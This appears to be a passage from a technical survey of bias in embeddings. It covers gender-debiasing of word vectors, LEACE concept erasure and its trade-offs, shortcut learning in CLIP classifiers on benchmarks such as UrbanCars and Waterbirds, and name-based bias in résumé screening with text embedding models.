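Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remained after the correction. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male before the correction and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, excluding words gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then sorted the corrected vectors into two groups by closeness alone. The groups matched the original leanings of 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% for the uncorrected vectors.

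They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender leaning of 88.9% of them after the correction, compared with 98.3% before. Guessing would give 50%. On another set of vectors, trained to confine gender to one removable coordinate, the classifier scored 96.5%.

A short calculation shows why so much remains. Split two word vectors w and v into a component along the gender direction (w_g and v_g) and a remainder (w_⊥ and v_⊥). Their similarity is then:

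w·v = w_g v_g + w_⊥·v_⊥

The correction deletes only the first term. In the Google News vectors, the gender component of an occupation averaged 0.08 in size. For two occupations with components of that size, the first term is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, so deleting it and rescaling changes their cosine similarity by less than 0.01. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Anyone who knows that those words used to lean female can infer that "nurse" did too, even though its gender component is now zero.

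For a list of professions, Gonen and Goldberg compared each word's original gender component with the number of male-leaning words among its nearest neighbours. The correlation was 0.747 before the correction and 0.606 after it.

Some of this remaining pattern reflects what words mean rather than prejudice. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but their meanings are related, and a correction that separated them would damage the embedding. Gonen and Goldberg were more concerned about systems later trained on the vectors. A classifier fitted to biased hiring decisions could learn to favour male-leaning words without using the gender direction.

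### Removing everything a linear classifier can find

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let data choose the directions instead of relying on word pairs. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats two steps:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the vectors.
2. Project out the direction that this classifier uses, then return to step 1 with the edited vectors.

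The procedure stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing. On another public set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, and the two gender clusters almost disappeared. Ten rounds reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten directions derived from hand-picked word pairs reduced it only to 80.7%.

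A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance for the type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg used. Whether gender appeared to be gone therefore depended on the choice of classifier. Much of the pattern among neighbouring words also remained, with the correlation falling from 0.852 to 0.734.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later showed that the many rounds were unnecessary. A single projection along the difference between the two groups' average vectors protected about as well against linear classifiers and changed each word's neighbours less.

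### LEACE: equal means and the smallest edit

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one projection can be enough. If every group has the same mean embedding, and only then, no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the logistic loss that developers commonly use to fit linear classifiers.

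With a convex loss, the loss at the average of several outputs is never higher than the average of their losses. A linear classifier's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean embedding. If all groups share one mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than a constant guess, the output at that mean. If the means differ, shifting its weights slightly towards the difference lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

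Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the one that changes the embeddings least, measured by the average squared distance moved. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their means, m the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. The edit is:

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The number in square brackets averages exactly 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting that multiple of δ from each embedding makes the group means equal. An ordinary projection also moves each embedding along δ, but it removes the whole component in that direction. LEACE uses the other coordinates to estimate how much of that component to keep.

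An example from the paper has four embeddings: (1, 2) and (−1, 0) in one group, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) in the other. The second coordinate equals the first plus 1 in one group and the first minus 1 in the other. Ordinary projection and LEACE both make the group means equal. Projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which gives an average squared change of 2. LEACE sets it equal to the first coordinate, which gives an average squared change of 1.

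LEACE needs examples labelled with the attribute to estimate the means, but it can then edit new embeddings without labels. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) explores using people's written profiles instead of labels. Classifiers predicted gender from language models' embeddings of these profiles with 66% to 75% accuracy, so the profiles are an imperfect substitute.

### Equal averages, unequal decisions

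The theorem applies directly to zero-shot classifiers because their scores are linear in the embedding. A group with mean embedding m_k has an average score of m_k·t for label vector t, so two groups with the same mean have the same average score for any label a user might write.

This holds as long as the program doesn't rescale the edited image embeddings to length 1, which could make the averages differ again. As with the linear edits described earlier, the user can transform the label vectors instead of the image embeddings. LEACE also adds a constant vector b to every embedding, so each label vector t then needs an offset of b·t.

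A classifier can select two groups at different rates even when their average scores are equal. Suppose both groups average 0.20 on a label and their scores follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. A threshold of 0.24 is two standard deviations above the mean for the first group but only one for the second. The classifier selects 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second, a demographic parity gap of 13.6 percentage points. Belrose and colleagues list "statistical parity" among the consequences of equal means, but they define it as equal average outputs.

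The same example shows that the theorem concerns loss, not accuracy. If the groups are equally large, guessing "second group" whenever the score exceeds 0.24 is right 56.8% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the same group.

A stricter correction would match the groups' whole distributions, not just their means. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) presents a learned projection that makes these distributions as similar as possible. If they matched exactly, every threshold would select the same share of each group.

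### Hiding an attribute or keeping it out of a decision

An organisation that shares embeddings may want to stop recipients from inferring people's gender by any method, while someone who runs a single zero-shot classifier may only want to keep gender from affecting its labels. People who debate whether erasure "works" often fail to distinguish these aims.

The first aim fails if information about the attribute remains after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA photographs from four encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. It tested 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the information to hide. Linear classifiers could barely recover the hidden attribute from new photographs, with average AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

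Better methods may narrow this gap, but Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embeddings, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) object that earlier methods typically define success as the failure of a chosen classifier or fairness test. Their own method removes information relative to a chosen family of functions, so its protection also depends on that choice.

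The second aim can be met even if some information about the attribute remains. In the bird example, editing only the label vectors corrected the label, although the photograph's embedding still contained information that the bird was on land. A classifier with two labels uses only one direction of an embedding that may have hundreds of dimensions, so the attribute can remain in other directions without affecting the decision.

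Tests on CLIP also suggest that removing gender information from embeddings does not reliably reduce gender gaps in the labels. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* used iterative nullspace projection to remove five gender directions. A linear classifier's accuracy at recognising gender fell from 94.7% to 67.7%, but the average demographic parity gap in zero-shot occupation labels fell only from 11.6 to 9.9 points. A rival method, which replaces 100 of the 512 coordinates with neutral values, reduced the gap almost as much, to 10.2 points, while leaving gender recognition at 94.0%.

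The two measures come from different collections of photographs, so the comparison is imperfect. The difference between 9.9 and 10.2 is also well within the margin of error.

Even a linear classifier can bring back a gender gap if it is fitted after the erasure. Belrose and colleagues used BERT, an older language model, to embed short biographies, then erased gender from the embeddings and predicted each person's profession. They measured the gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in each profession, then took the root mean square across professions. Erasure lowered this average gap from 19.8 points to 8.4, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points.

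This doesn't contradict the theorem. Women and men had the same mean embedding overall, but their means could still differ among nurses or among surgeons, and a refitted classifier can use those differences. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so in their own classification tests they fitted each round's gender classifier within one randomly chosen profession.

### The cost when the attribute and the label are related

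Equalizing the mean scores of women and men can also make a fair score unfair. Suppose 30% of the women and 12% of the men in a collection are nurses. Suppose also that a classifier's "nurse" score averages 0.26 for nurses and 0.20 for everyone else, regardless of gender. The average is then 0.218 for women and about 0.207 for men. This gap of 0.011 arises only because a larger share of the women are nurses.

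Erasure has to close this gap. If it does so by lowering all the women's scores relative to the men's, female nurses end up 0.011 below male nurses. At CLIP's usual scale, this cuts their odds of the label "nurse", against a label with unchanged scores, to about a third of the men's. In general, the required shift is:

shift = difference in the label's true frequency × difference in score between the classes

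He and colleagues prove that the conflict is unavoidable for linear scores. When the label and the attribute are related, no score that separates the classes on average can have equal group means both overall and within each class.

Ravfogel and colleagues measured how the loss of accuracy grows as the erased attribute becomes more strongly related to the label. They predicted whether tweets were happy or sad, and varied how many of each were written in African American English. When half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were, erasing information about the writer's group lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, although the gap between the groups in how often the classifier recognised their sentiment also fell, from 45 points to 15.

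In 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, He and colleagues found a similar drop in performance. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest drain, which is a sign of past treatment. About 88% of the images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Erasing the drain attribute with LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

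The loss was greatest for treated patients, where the AUC for telling collapsed lungs with a drain from images showing neither fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. Some of this loss is arguably welcome, because a classifier that relies on drains is detecting treatment instead of disease. But the AUC also fell from 0.886 to 0.808 when no image had a drain, so the erasure removed useful medical information too. A small neural network's AUC fell by only 0.021, which shows that much of the information remained in nonlinear form.

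The researchers' alternative makes the means equal separately among images with and without a collapsed lung. In a zero-shot classifier, female and male nurses would similarly have equal average "nurse" scores, while women and men overall could still differ. On the X-rays, the alternative raised the linear classifier's AUC back to 0.865. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the drain was about as easy to detect as after ordinary LEACE. On CelebA, the alternative helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly related, and its average advantage across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

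These experiments used fitted classifiers, so the drawback may be larger or smaller for label vectors. The alternative also needs examples labelled with both the attribute and the correct answer.

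## UrbanCars: label distances and fitted classifiers compared on the same embeddings

Few studies test a zero-shot classifier and a fitted one on the same embeddings, though the comparison helps separate the encoder's contribution to a bias from the classifier's. Mertia and colleagues tested both on UrbanCars, using embeddings from a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. On the hardest group of images, the zero-shot classifier, which picks the label whose embedding is nearest the image's, was never right, while the fitted linear classifier was right 38.71% of the time. After a correction learned from class labels, both reached 81.18% accuracy on this group.

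### Two shortcuts at once

*A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of images made by pasting a car and a second object onto a background. The classifier must tell city cars from country cars. A city car usually appears on a street beside something like a fire hydrant, and a country car usually appears in a field beside something like a cow. The background and the second object are both shortcuts, spurious attributes that a classifier can rely on instead of the car.

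According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images. The two vary independently, so of the 4,000 training images of each type of car, about 3,610 match on both, 190 have only the background wrong, 190 have only the object wrong, and 10 have both wrong. The test images cover all eight combinations of car, background and object equally, with about 62 images of each.

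Mertia and colleagues report four measures. Overall accuracy covers all the test images. Worst-background accuracy covers only cars in front of the wrong kind of background, and is the score for whichever type of car is classified less accurately. Worst-object accuracy is the equivalent score for cars beside the wrong kind of object. Worst-joint accuracy covers cars with both the wrong background and the wrong object, such as a country car in a street beside a fire hydrant.

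| UrbanCars accuracy (%) | Overall | Worst background | Worst object | Worst joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label distances | 50.00 | 4.03 | 13.71 | 0.00 |
| Linear classifier | 81.18 | 68.55 | 65.32 | 38.71 |
| Corrected, label distances | 89.78 | 85.48 | 84.95 | 81.18 |
| Corrected, linear classifier | 90.59 | 85.22 | 83.60 | 81.18 |

Worst-joint accuracy is measured on only 62 test images, so one image changes it by 1.6 points, and the figure of 38.71% (24 of 62) has a standard error of about 6 points. The gaps in the last column are much larger than this standard error, but differences of a few points between methods mean little.

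### Why naming the attributes did not help

Mertia and colleagues also tested several earlier corrections, both with label distances and with a linear classifier fitted to the corrected embeddings:

| Worst-joint accuracy (%) | Label distances | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.00 | 38.71 |
| RoboShot | 0.00 | 8.06 |
| PRISM | 1.61 | 3.23 |
| PRISM, given the true attributes | 30.65 | 17.74 |
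| PRISM-mini | 6.45 | 11.29 |
| PRISM-mini, given the true attributes | 9.68 | 20.97 |
| FairerCLIP | 58.06 | 8.06 |
| SEM | 61.29 | 38.71 |

SEM is a recent method that weakens the parts of a label vector that respond to unrelated captions as well as to the class name. It does not change the image embeddings, so a linear classifier fitted to them scores the same with or without SEM.

The language model that names the attributes for RoboShot and PRISM can predict that country cars appear in the countryside. But the second shortcut comes from how Li and colleagues assembled the pictures, and Mertia and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be predictable from general knowledge. They therefore gave PRISM descriptions that name both true attributes, such as a country car on a dirt road beside a fire hydrant. Accuracy with label distances rose to 30.65%, so incorrect attributes were part of the problem.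 The linear classifier still did worse on PRISM's embeddings than on the original ones.

Mertia and colleagues think the likely reason is that the two shortcuts overlap. The background and object directions they derived from text had a cosine similarity of 0.58. When a method removes one direction, they argue, part of the other remains and the classifier relies on that instead. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* takes its title from this pattern, in which suppressing one shortcut increases reliance on another.

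The geometry only partly supports this. If the directions were perpendicular, removing the background direction would leave all of the object direction. With a cosine of 0.58, it leaves √(1 − 0.58²), or about 81%, so the overlap slightly helps. The overlap does hurt when a method subtracts the directions one after the other. An embedding that lies entirely along the object direction keeps 47% of its length after both subtractions, because the second brings back some of the background direction with its sign reversed. Projecting out both directions together leaves nothing of that embedding, whatever the overlap. PRISM-mini does this, yet it reached only 20.97% when given the true attributes, so the overlap between the shortcuts can't be the whole explanation.

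Damage to the information about the cars is a more likely cause, as Mertia and colleagues also suggest. Words like "urban" and "country" describe the cars as well as the backgrounds, so a direction built from them can include part of the difference between the cars. Even with the true attributes, the linear classifier's overall accuracy fell from 81.18% to 76.61% with PRISM-mini and to 67.94% with PRISM. Directions built from text may also miss part of how a street or a cow looks in images. The classifier then has weaker evidence about the car, while any remaining trace of a shortcut still predicts the correct label for 95% of its training images.

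*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) trained networks from scratch on small images with four artificial shortcuts and found that correcting only some of them achieved little. With all four corrected, worst-group accuracy reached 70.9% in the most favourable setting. With only the weakest left uncorrected, it was 22.1%, and no other partial correction helped appreciably. The networks relied on the uncorrected shortcuts about as much as before, so in this case partial correction failed because those shortcuts remained, not because their influence grew.

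### Learning from the closest pairs

The correction that reached 81.18% doesn't need the name of any attribute. It uses the fact that changing the background moves an UrbanCars image almost as far in the embedding space as changing the car does. Two pictures of different cars can therefore lie very close together if they share a background or an object. The method has four steps:

1. Compare every city car in the training set with every country car, which gives 16 million pairs, and keep the pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. On UrbanCars, 986 pairs remain.
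2. Pick a similar number of pairs that show the same type of car but lie far apart.
3. Learn a matrix W, starting from the identity matrix, that pushes the pairs from step 1 apart and pulls the pairs from step 2 together. A pair stops counting once its similarity passes a set margin.
4. Classify Wx instead of x, either by its similarity to the original label vectors or with a linear classifier fitted to the training images.

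Only 18.1% of all the pairs in step 1 share a shortcut. Among the 986 closest pairs, 94.8% share at least one and 47.6% share both. Mertia and colleagues used the attribute labels to count these pairs but not to train W.

The invented bird space shows why separating such pairs reduces the bias. A waterbird on land at (0.53, −0.85) and a landbird on land at (−0.53, −0.85) have a cosine similarity of 0.44. A matrix can push them apart by shrinking what they share, which is the background, so nobody has to identify the background coordinate beforehand. Halving that coordinate lowers their similarity to −0.22 and raises the similarity between the waterbird on land and a waterbird on water from −0.44 to 0.22.

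The pushing and the pulling work best together. In single runs on UrbanCars, worst-joint accuracy was 83.87% with both, 48.39% with pushing alone and 6.45% with pulling alone.

The method still depends on training images that are exceptions to the shortcuts. When cars from two different classes share a background, that background must be mismatched for one of them. If every training image matched its class on both shortcuts, no such pair would exist.

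With label distances, as with RoboShot, leaving the image embeddings unchanged and replacing each label vector t_c with Wᵀt_c would give the same predictions. The corrected rule is therefore still a linear classifier on the original embeddings, so the frozen embeddings already contained enough information for a linear rule to classify about 81% of the hardest group correctly. Neither the label text nor ordinary fitting produced the right weights. They came from learning W with the class labels of 8,000 training images, so the zero-shot classifier had been missing supervision for the task.

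### How much of the gap comes from the label vectors

An overall accuracy of 50% on two equally common classes is no better than guessing. Reliance on the background alone could produce that figure, since half the test images have the wrong background, but it would not explain the worst-object accuracy of 13.71%. Half the cars beside the wrong object have the right background, so a classifier that followed only the background would get about half of them right.

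The four figures fit better with a classifier that chose one label far too often and perhaps also relied on both shortcuts. If the same type of car did worst on both the background and the object measure, the classifier must have given the other label to at least two-thirds of the test images. A score offset might correct much of that error, but Mertia and colleagues did not test one.

The wording of the labels may have contributed to the 0% score. Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country" when they tested models on UrbanCars, because these also describe the backgrounds. They used "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for city cars, and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. With these labels and no correction or fitting, models trained on OpenAI's data averaged 48.7% on the worst group, and the best of the 194 models reached 86.4%, so a score of 0% is not typical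 of zero-shot classification on this benchmark. The descriptions that Mertia and colleagues wrote for PRISM use the terms "urban car" and "country car". If their labels did too, the label vectors pointed partly towards the backgrounds.

Other work also suggests that the label vectors are a source of error. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) found that more specific terms for the objects consistently raised worst-group accuracy, while the phrasing of the rest of the prompt mattered little. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), enlarging the text encoder beyond a certain size lowered zero-shot accuracy but did not hurt linear classifiers fitted to the image embeddings. The image embeddings evidently kept their information, but classification with the label vectors used it less effectively.

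SEM provides the most direct evidence on UrbanCars because it changes only the label vectors. It raised worst-joint accuracy from 0% to 61.29%, well above the uncorrected linear classifier's 38.71%. Much of the gap between 0% and 38.71% therefore reflects one particular pair of label vectors. FairerCLIP reached 58.06%, but it learns from images as well as text. SEM's result still depends partly on labels, because Mertia and colleagues tuned the settings of every competing method and reported the best configuration they found.

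Their own method's result with label distances, 81.18%, is also less certain than it looks. It is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 2.28 points, and a separate run in the supplement, on the same balanced classes, reached only 66.13%. The result with the linear classifier is more secure, because the corresponding single run reached 83.87%.

### When fitting makes the bias worse

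A fitted classifier learns the shortcuts in its own training set, and these can be stronger than the associations from pretraining. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, compared several classifiers on frozen CLIP embeddings:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
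| Label distances | 36.6 | 74.0 | 25.7 | 62.1 |
| Linear classifier | 7.9 | 11.9 | 65.9 | 28.3 |
| Both combined | 49.8 | 85.6 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Adapter | 60.8 | 36.1 | 78.4 | 36.7 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 | 90.0 | 86.9 | 84.6 |

On CelebA with the ResNet-50 encoder, replacing label distances with a fitted linear classifier lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9% but raised average accuracy from 81.9% to 94.7%. Blond men make up only about 1% of CelebA's training images, so a classifier can reach high average accuracy by almost never calling a man blond. The label vectors were not fitted to those proportions. On Waterbirds, the same kind of classifier did worse than label distances with one encoder and much better with the other.

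Combining the two classifiers' predictions worked better on CelebA than using either alone. Their errors probably come from different sources, so each can correct some of the other's.

*From What to How* (2025) found a similar pattern on ImageNet. CLIP's text labels were less affected by spurious correlations than linear classifiers trained on its embeddings, but the labels did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with pictures that contained misleading writing.

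The ranking also varied when Mertia and colleagues repeated their comparison on three benchmarks with one shortcut each. BAR has images of six human actions, each with a typical setting. In BFFHQ, the task is to classify faces by age, and the shortcut is another demographic attribute. The percentages after the benchmark names in the table are the share of training images that are exceptions to the shortcut. PRISM and SEM use label distances.

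| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Label distances | PRISM | SEM | Linear classifier | W, label distances | W, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 5% | 39.60 | 67.91 | 52.30 | 73.67 | 81.95 | 80.01 |
| BAR, 1% | 74.65 | 76.06 | 66.20 | 70.42 | 87.79 | 83.10 |
| BAR, 5% | 74.65 | 76.06 | 66.20 | 78.87 | 87.79 | 84.51 |
| BFFHQ, 0.5% | 37.60 | 87.60 | 88.40 | 78.00 | 88.00 | 84.00 |
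| BFFHQ, 5% | 37.60 | 87.60 | 88.40 | 92.00 | 95.47 | 95.87 |

On BAR, the linear classifier did worse than label distances when 1% of its training images were exceptions, but better when 5% were. On BFFHQ, its accuracy rose by 14 points as exceptions became more common. The accuracy of label distances stayed the same because they don't use the training images.

PRISM failed on UrbanCars but not on these benchmarks. On BFFHQ, it raised worst-group accuracy with label distances by 50 points and beat the uncorrected linear classifier when exceptions were rare. On Waterbirds, it gained 28 points to reach 67.91%, still below the uncorrected linear classifier's 73.67%. SEM did slightly better than W on BFFHQ at 0.5% but lowered accuracy on BAR. RoboShot fell to 0% on BAR and 2.80% on BFFHQ. Guessing the attribute seems to work best when there is only one and it can be inferred from ordinary knowledge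 about the classes, but even then it isn't reliable.

The choice of encoder mattered about as much as the correction. On UrbanCars, a linear classifier fitted to DINOv3 embeddings scored 80.65% on the worst-joint measure with no correction and 83.87% with W. With SigLIP embeddings, W raised the score from 62.90% to 87.10%. DINOv3 learns from images alone and has no text encoder, so it can't make label vectors, but a fitted classifier doesn't need them.

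### Last-layer retraining and adapters

The idea that biased networks contain the information needed for unbiased decisions predates this comparison. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an image network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the backgrounds.

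Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, discards the final layer and fits a new one on a small set of images drawn equally from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard Waterbirds data and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. The networks had already been trained on the task, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for a frozen CLIP encoder.

The gain comes mainly from the balance of the new data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the proportions of the groups in both training stages. Retraining the last layer helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. They also found that some versions of the method that seemed to work without group labels balanced the groups indirectly, for instance by giving more weight to images the first classifier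 got wrong. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and found that it could improve results for the worst groups but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

A balanced set drawn from UrbanCars' training images would have only about 80 images across the eight groups, because each type of car has about 10 images with both attributes wrong. Mertia and colleagues did not fit a linear classifier to group-balanced data, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 38.71% to 81.18% this simple step would have achieved.

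An adapter is a small network that transforms each image embedding before the classifier compares it with the label vectors. Zhang and Ré's adapters have two layers and at most about 1% as many parameters as the encoder. When Zhang and Ré trained them only to bring each image closer to its correct label, the adapters learned CelebA's shortcut and scored 36.1% with ResNet-50.

Their contrastive version adds comparisons between images. Training moves an image that the zero-shot classifier gets wrong towards images of the same class that it gets right, and away from the nearest images of other classes. This raised the score to 90.0%. Mertia and colleagues' method is closely related, since it also separates near neighbours from different classes, but it uses a single matrix and does not need the zero-shot predictions. On two benchmarks whose groups are subtypes of a class or come from different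 data sources, ordinary adapters did better than the contrastive version with ResNet-50.

A more recent, related method, *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), uses prompt tuning and leaves the image embeddings unchanged. It uses a vision-language model to guess the spurious attribute of each training image, so nobody has to label it.

### How many labels each method needs

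| Method | Class labels | Attribute information |
|---|---|---|
| Label distances | None | None |
| PRISM, RoboShot | None | Guesses from a language model |
| SEM | None | None |
| Last-layer retraining | A small balanced set | Labels for every image in that set |
| Contrastive adapter | The training set | Labels for validation images |
| Mertia and colleagues' matrix | The training set (8,000 images on UrbanCars) | None for training |

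A small number of labels can be enough. Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter raised worst-group accuracy by 20.8 points over zero-shot classification when trained on only 100 Waterbirds images, one of them from the smallest group.

A classifier is no longer zero-shot once labelled examples of the task help set its weights, even if its final step compares an image with label text. Mertia and colleagues' corrected label distances are therefore a fitted classifier, because their weights Wᵀt_c depend on the training labels as well as on the text. A user could apply the same W to a new label, such as "bus", without labelled images of buses, but the researchers did not test whether the correction works for new labels.

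A method can also avoid task labels by using more of what the encoder computes. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, use CLIP's own scores to estimate which patches of an image show the object and which show the background. They combine the object's embedding with other backgrounds and subtract the score that the original background would get alone. They report higher average and worst-group accuracy without retraining.

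Methods that train without labels usually still need some labels to choose their settings. For example, a user would need test images labelled by car, background and object to pick the best of the 194 models for UrbanCars. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all research on spurious correlations uses group-labelled images for tuning, and they recommend that anyone who has such images also use them to fit a better classifier.

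## Résumé screening: how associations in text embeddings become selection rates

Employers can use text embeddings to sort job applicants without training a model on past hiring decisions. A program embeds the job description and every résumé, ranks the résumés by their similarity to the description, and passes the top of the list to a recruiter. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated this procedure and found that it usually favoured résumés with names common among White Americans over otherwise identical ones with names common among Black Americans.

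This was a simulation, not a test of any employer's system. It also ranked many résumés against one job, whereas a zero-shot classifier compares one input with several labels. The arithmetic is otherwise the same. The job description's embedding takes the place of a label vector, and the procedure uses no examples of good and bad hires.

### The same résumés under 80 names

Wilson and Caliskan tested three open embedding models: E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three derive from the language model Mistral-7B and were trained with contrastive objectives for general tasks such as document search, not for hiring.

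The researchers took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations from chief executive to secondary school teacher. At the top of each résumé they put one of 80 first names (20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men) and the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White person. They compared every version of each résumé with every job description in the same occupation, which gave more than three million similarity scores per model.

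When names were removed, the average cosine similarity between résumés and job descriptions was 0.0437 higher within the same occupation than across occupations. The models can therefore distinguish between occupations, but this doesn't show that they can distinguish a good accountant from a mediocre one.

For each job description, the researchers selected the most similar 10% of résumés. They then used a chi-square test, which checks whether the groups' shares of the selected résumés differ by more than chance would explain. Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison:

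| Names compared | First group favoured (%) | Second group favoured (%) | No significant difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Men's and women's | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men's and Black men's | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black women's and Black men's | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| White women's and Black women's | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| White men's and White women's | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |

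The figures of 8.6% and 6.3% don't match any whole number of tests out of 27, so the counts behind them are unclear. The overall preference for men is also hard to reconcile with the rows below it, because women's names did better among both Black and White applicants. These results don't necessarily conflict, since each comparison had its own pool and cutoff, but the gender result deserves less weight than the finding that White men's names were preferred to Black men's in every test.

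The preferences didn't follow the make-up of the workforce. Women's names did better in some tests for engineers, although only 15% of engineers in the United States are women. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that the models treat White and male as a default, instead of linking particular groups to particular jobs. In the terms used for CLIP, this looks more like representation bias than association bias.

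### Rare names and short résumés

The White names in the main experiment were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the Black names, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. When the researchers used White names about as frequent as the Black names, the result reversed, with Black names doing better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

The main result therefore doesn't show that the models respond to race alone. If models favour common names, Black applicants may still be selected less often in practice, but partly because their names are less common.

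The second set of names differed in more than frequency, because it included Elmer, Ethel and Mildred, which may suggest older applicants. The frequency counts are also rough because they include every use of a word. "May" ranks as the most common name, presumably because of the month and the verb. The full name "John Williams" appears 643,330 times in the corpus, while "Mohammad Williams" appears three times. Mohammad, Ahmad and Abdul are among the 20 names for Black men, so some of the measured difference could reflect associations with religion.

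Shortening the résumé to a name and a job title made the name a larger part of the text and increased its effect, but did not consistently strengthen the original preference. The share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and the whole increase favoured women's names. For race, the share rose only from 93.7% to 96.2%, but Black names now did better in 33.3% of tests.

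### How a small shift changes who gets selected

The effect of a name on selection rates depends on how much applicants' scores differ for other reasons. Suppose the scores are cosine similarities that follow a bell curve within each of two equally large groups, an employer selects the top 10% overall, and one group's names lower its scores by 0.002. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.02, the employer selects 9.1% of that group and 10.9% of the other. If the standard deviation is 0.004, the same shift produces rates of 5.8% and 14.2%.

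The percentages of significant tests don't show how large the gaps were, because with enough résumés even a tiny difference becomes significant. The chi-square test also treats the selected résumés as independent, although they share only 20 first names per group. If "John" scores high on one résumé, it may well score high on hundreds. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, describes the same problem in another audit of embedding models. A test that treated hundreds of millions of similarities as independent, though they came from a few thousand biographies, returned a p-value near zero for a difference of only 0.0046.

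Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, went back to the résumé data to measure the gap. They had GritLM select 50 applicants for a job, then compared the selection rates for White men and Black men by dividing the lower rate by the higher. The ratio averaged 0.763. It fell below 0.8, a common US rule of thumb for discrimination, in 55.4% of cases, and below 0.666 in 20.7%.

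Chance alone could produce much of this. If a coin toss decided which group filled each of the 50 places, the ratio would average about 0.81, falling below 0.8 in 48% of cases and below 0.666 in 12%. Chance may actually produce such low ratios less often, because versions of the same résumé get similar scores, which tends to balance the list. The ratio also doesn't show which group did worse. The typical disadvantage with this model may therefore be modest for a single job. But all 27 tests found a difference in the same direction, and a modest disadvantage repeated in every application can deprive someone of many interviews.

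### Audits of newer models

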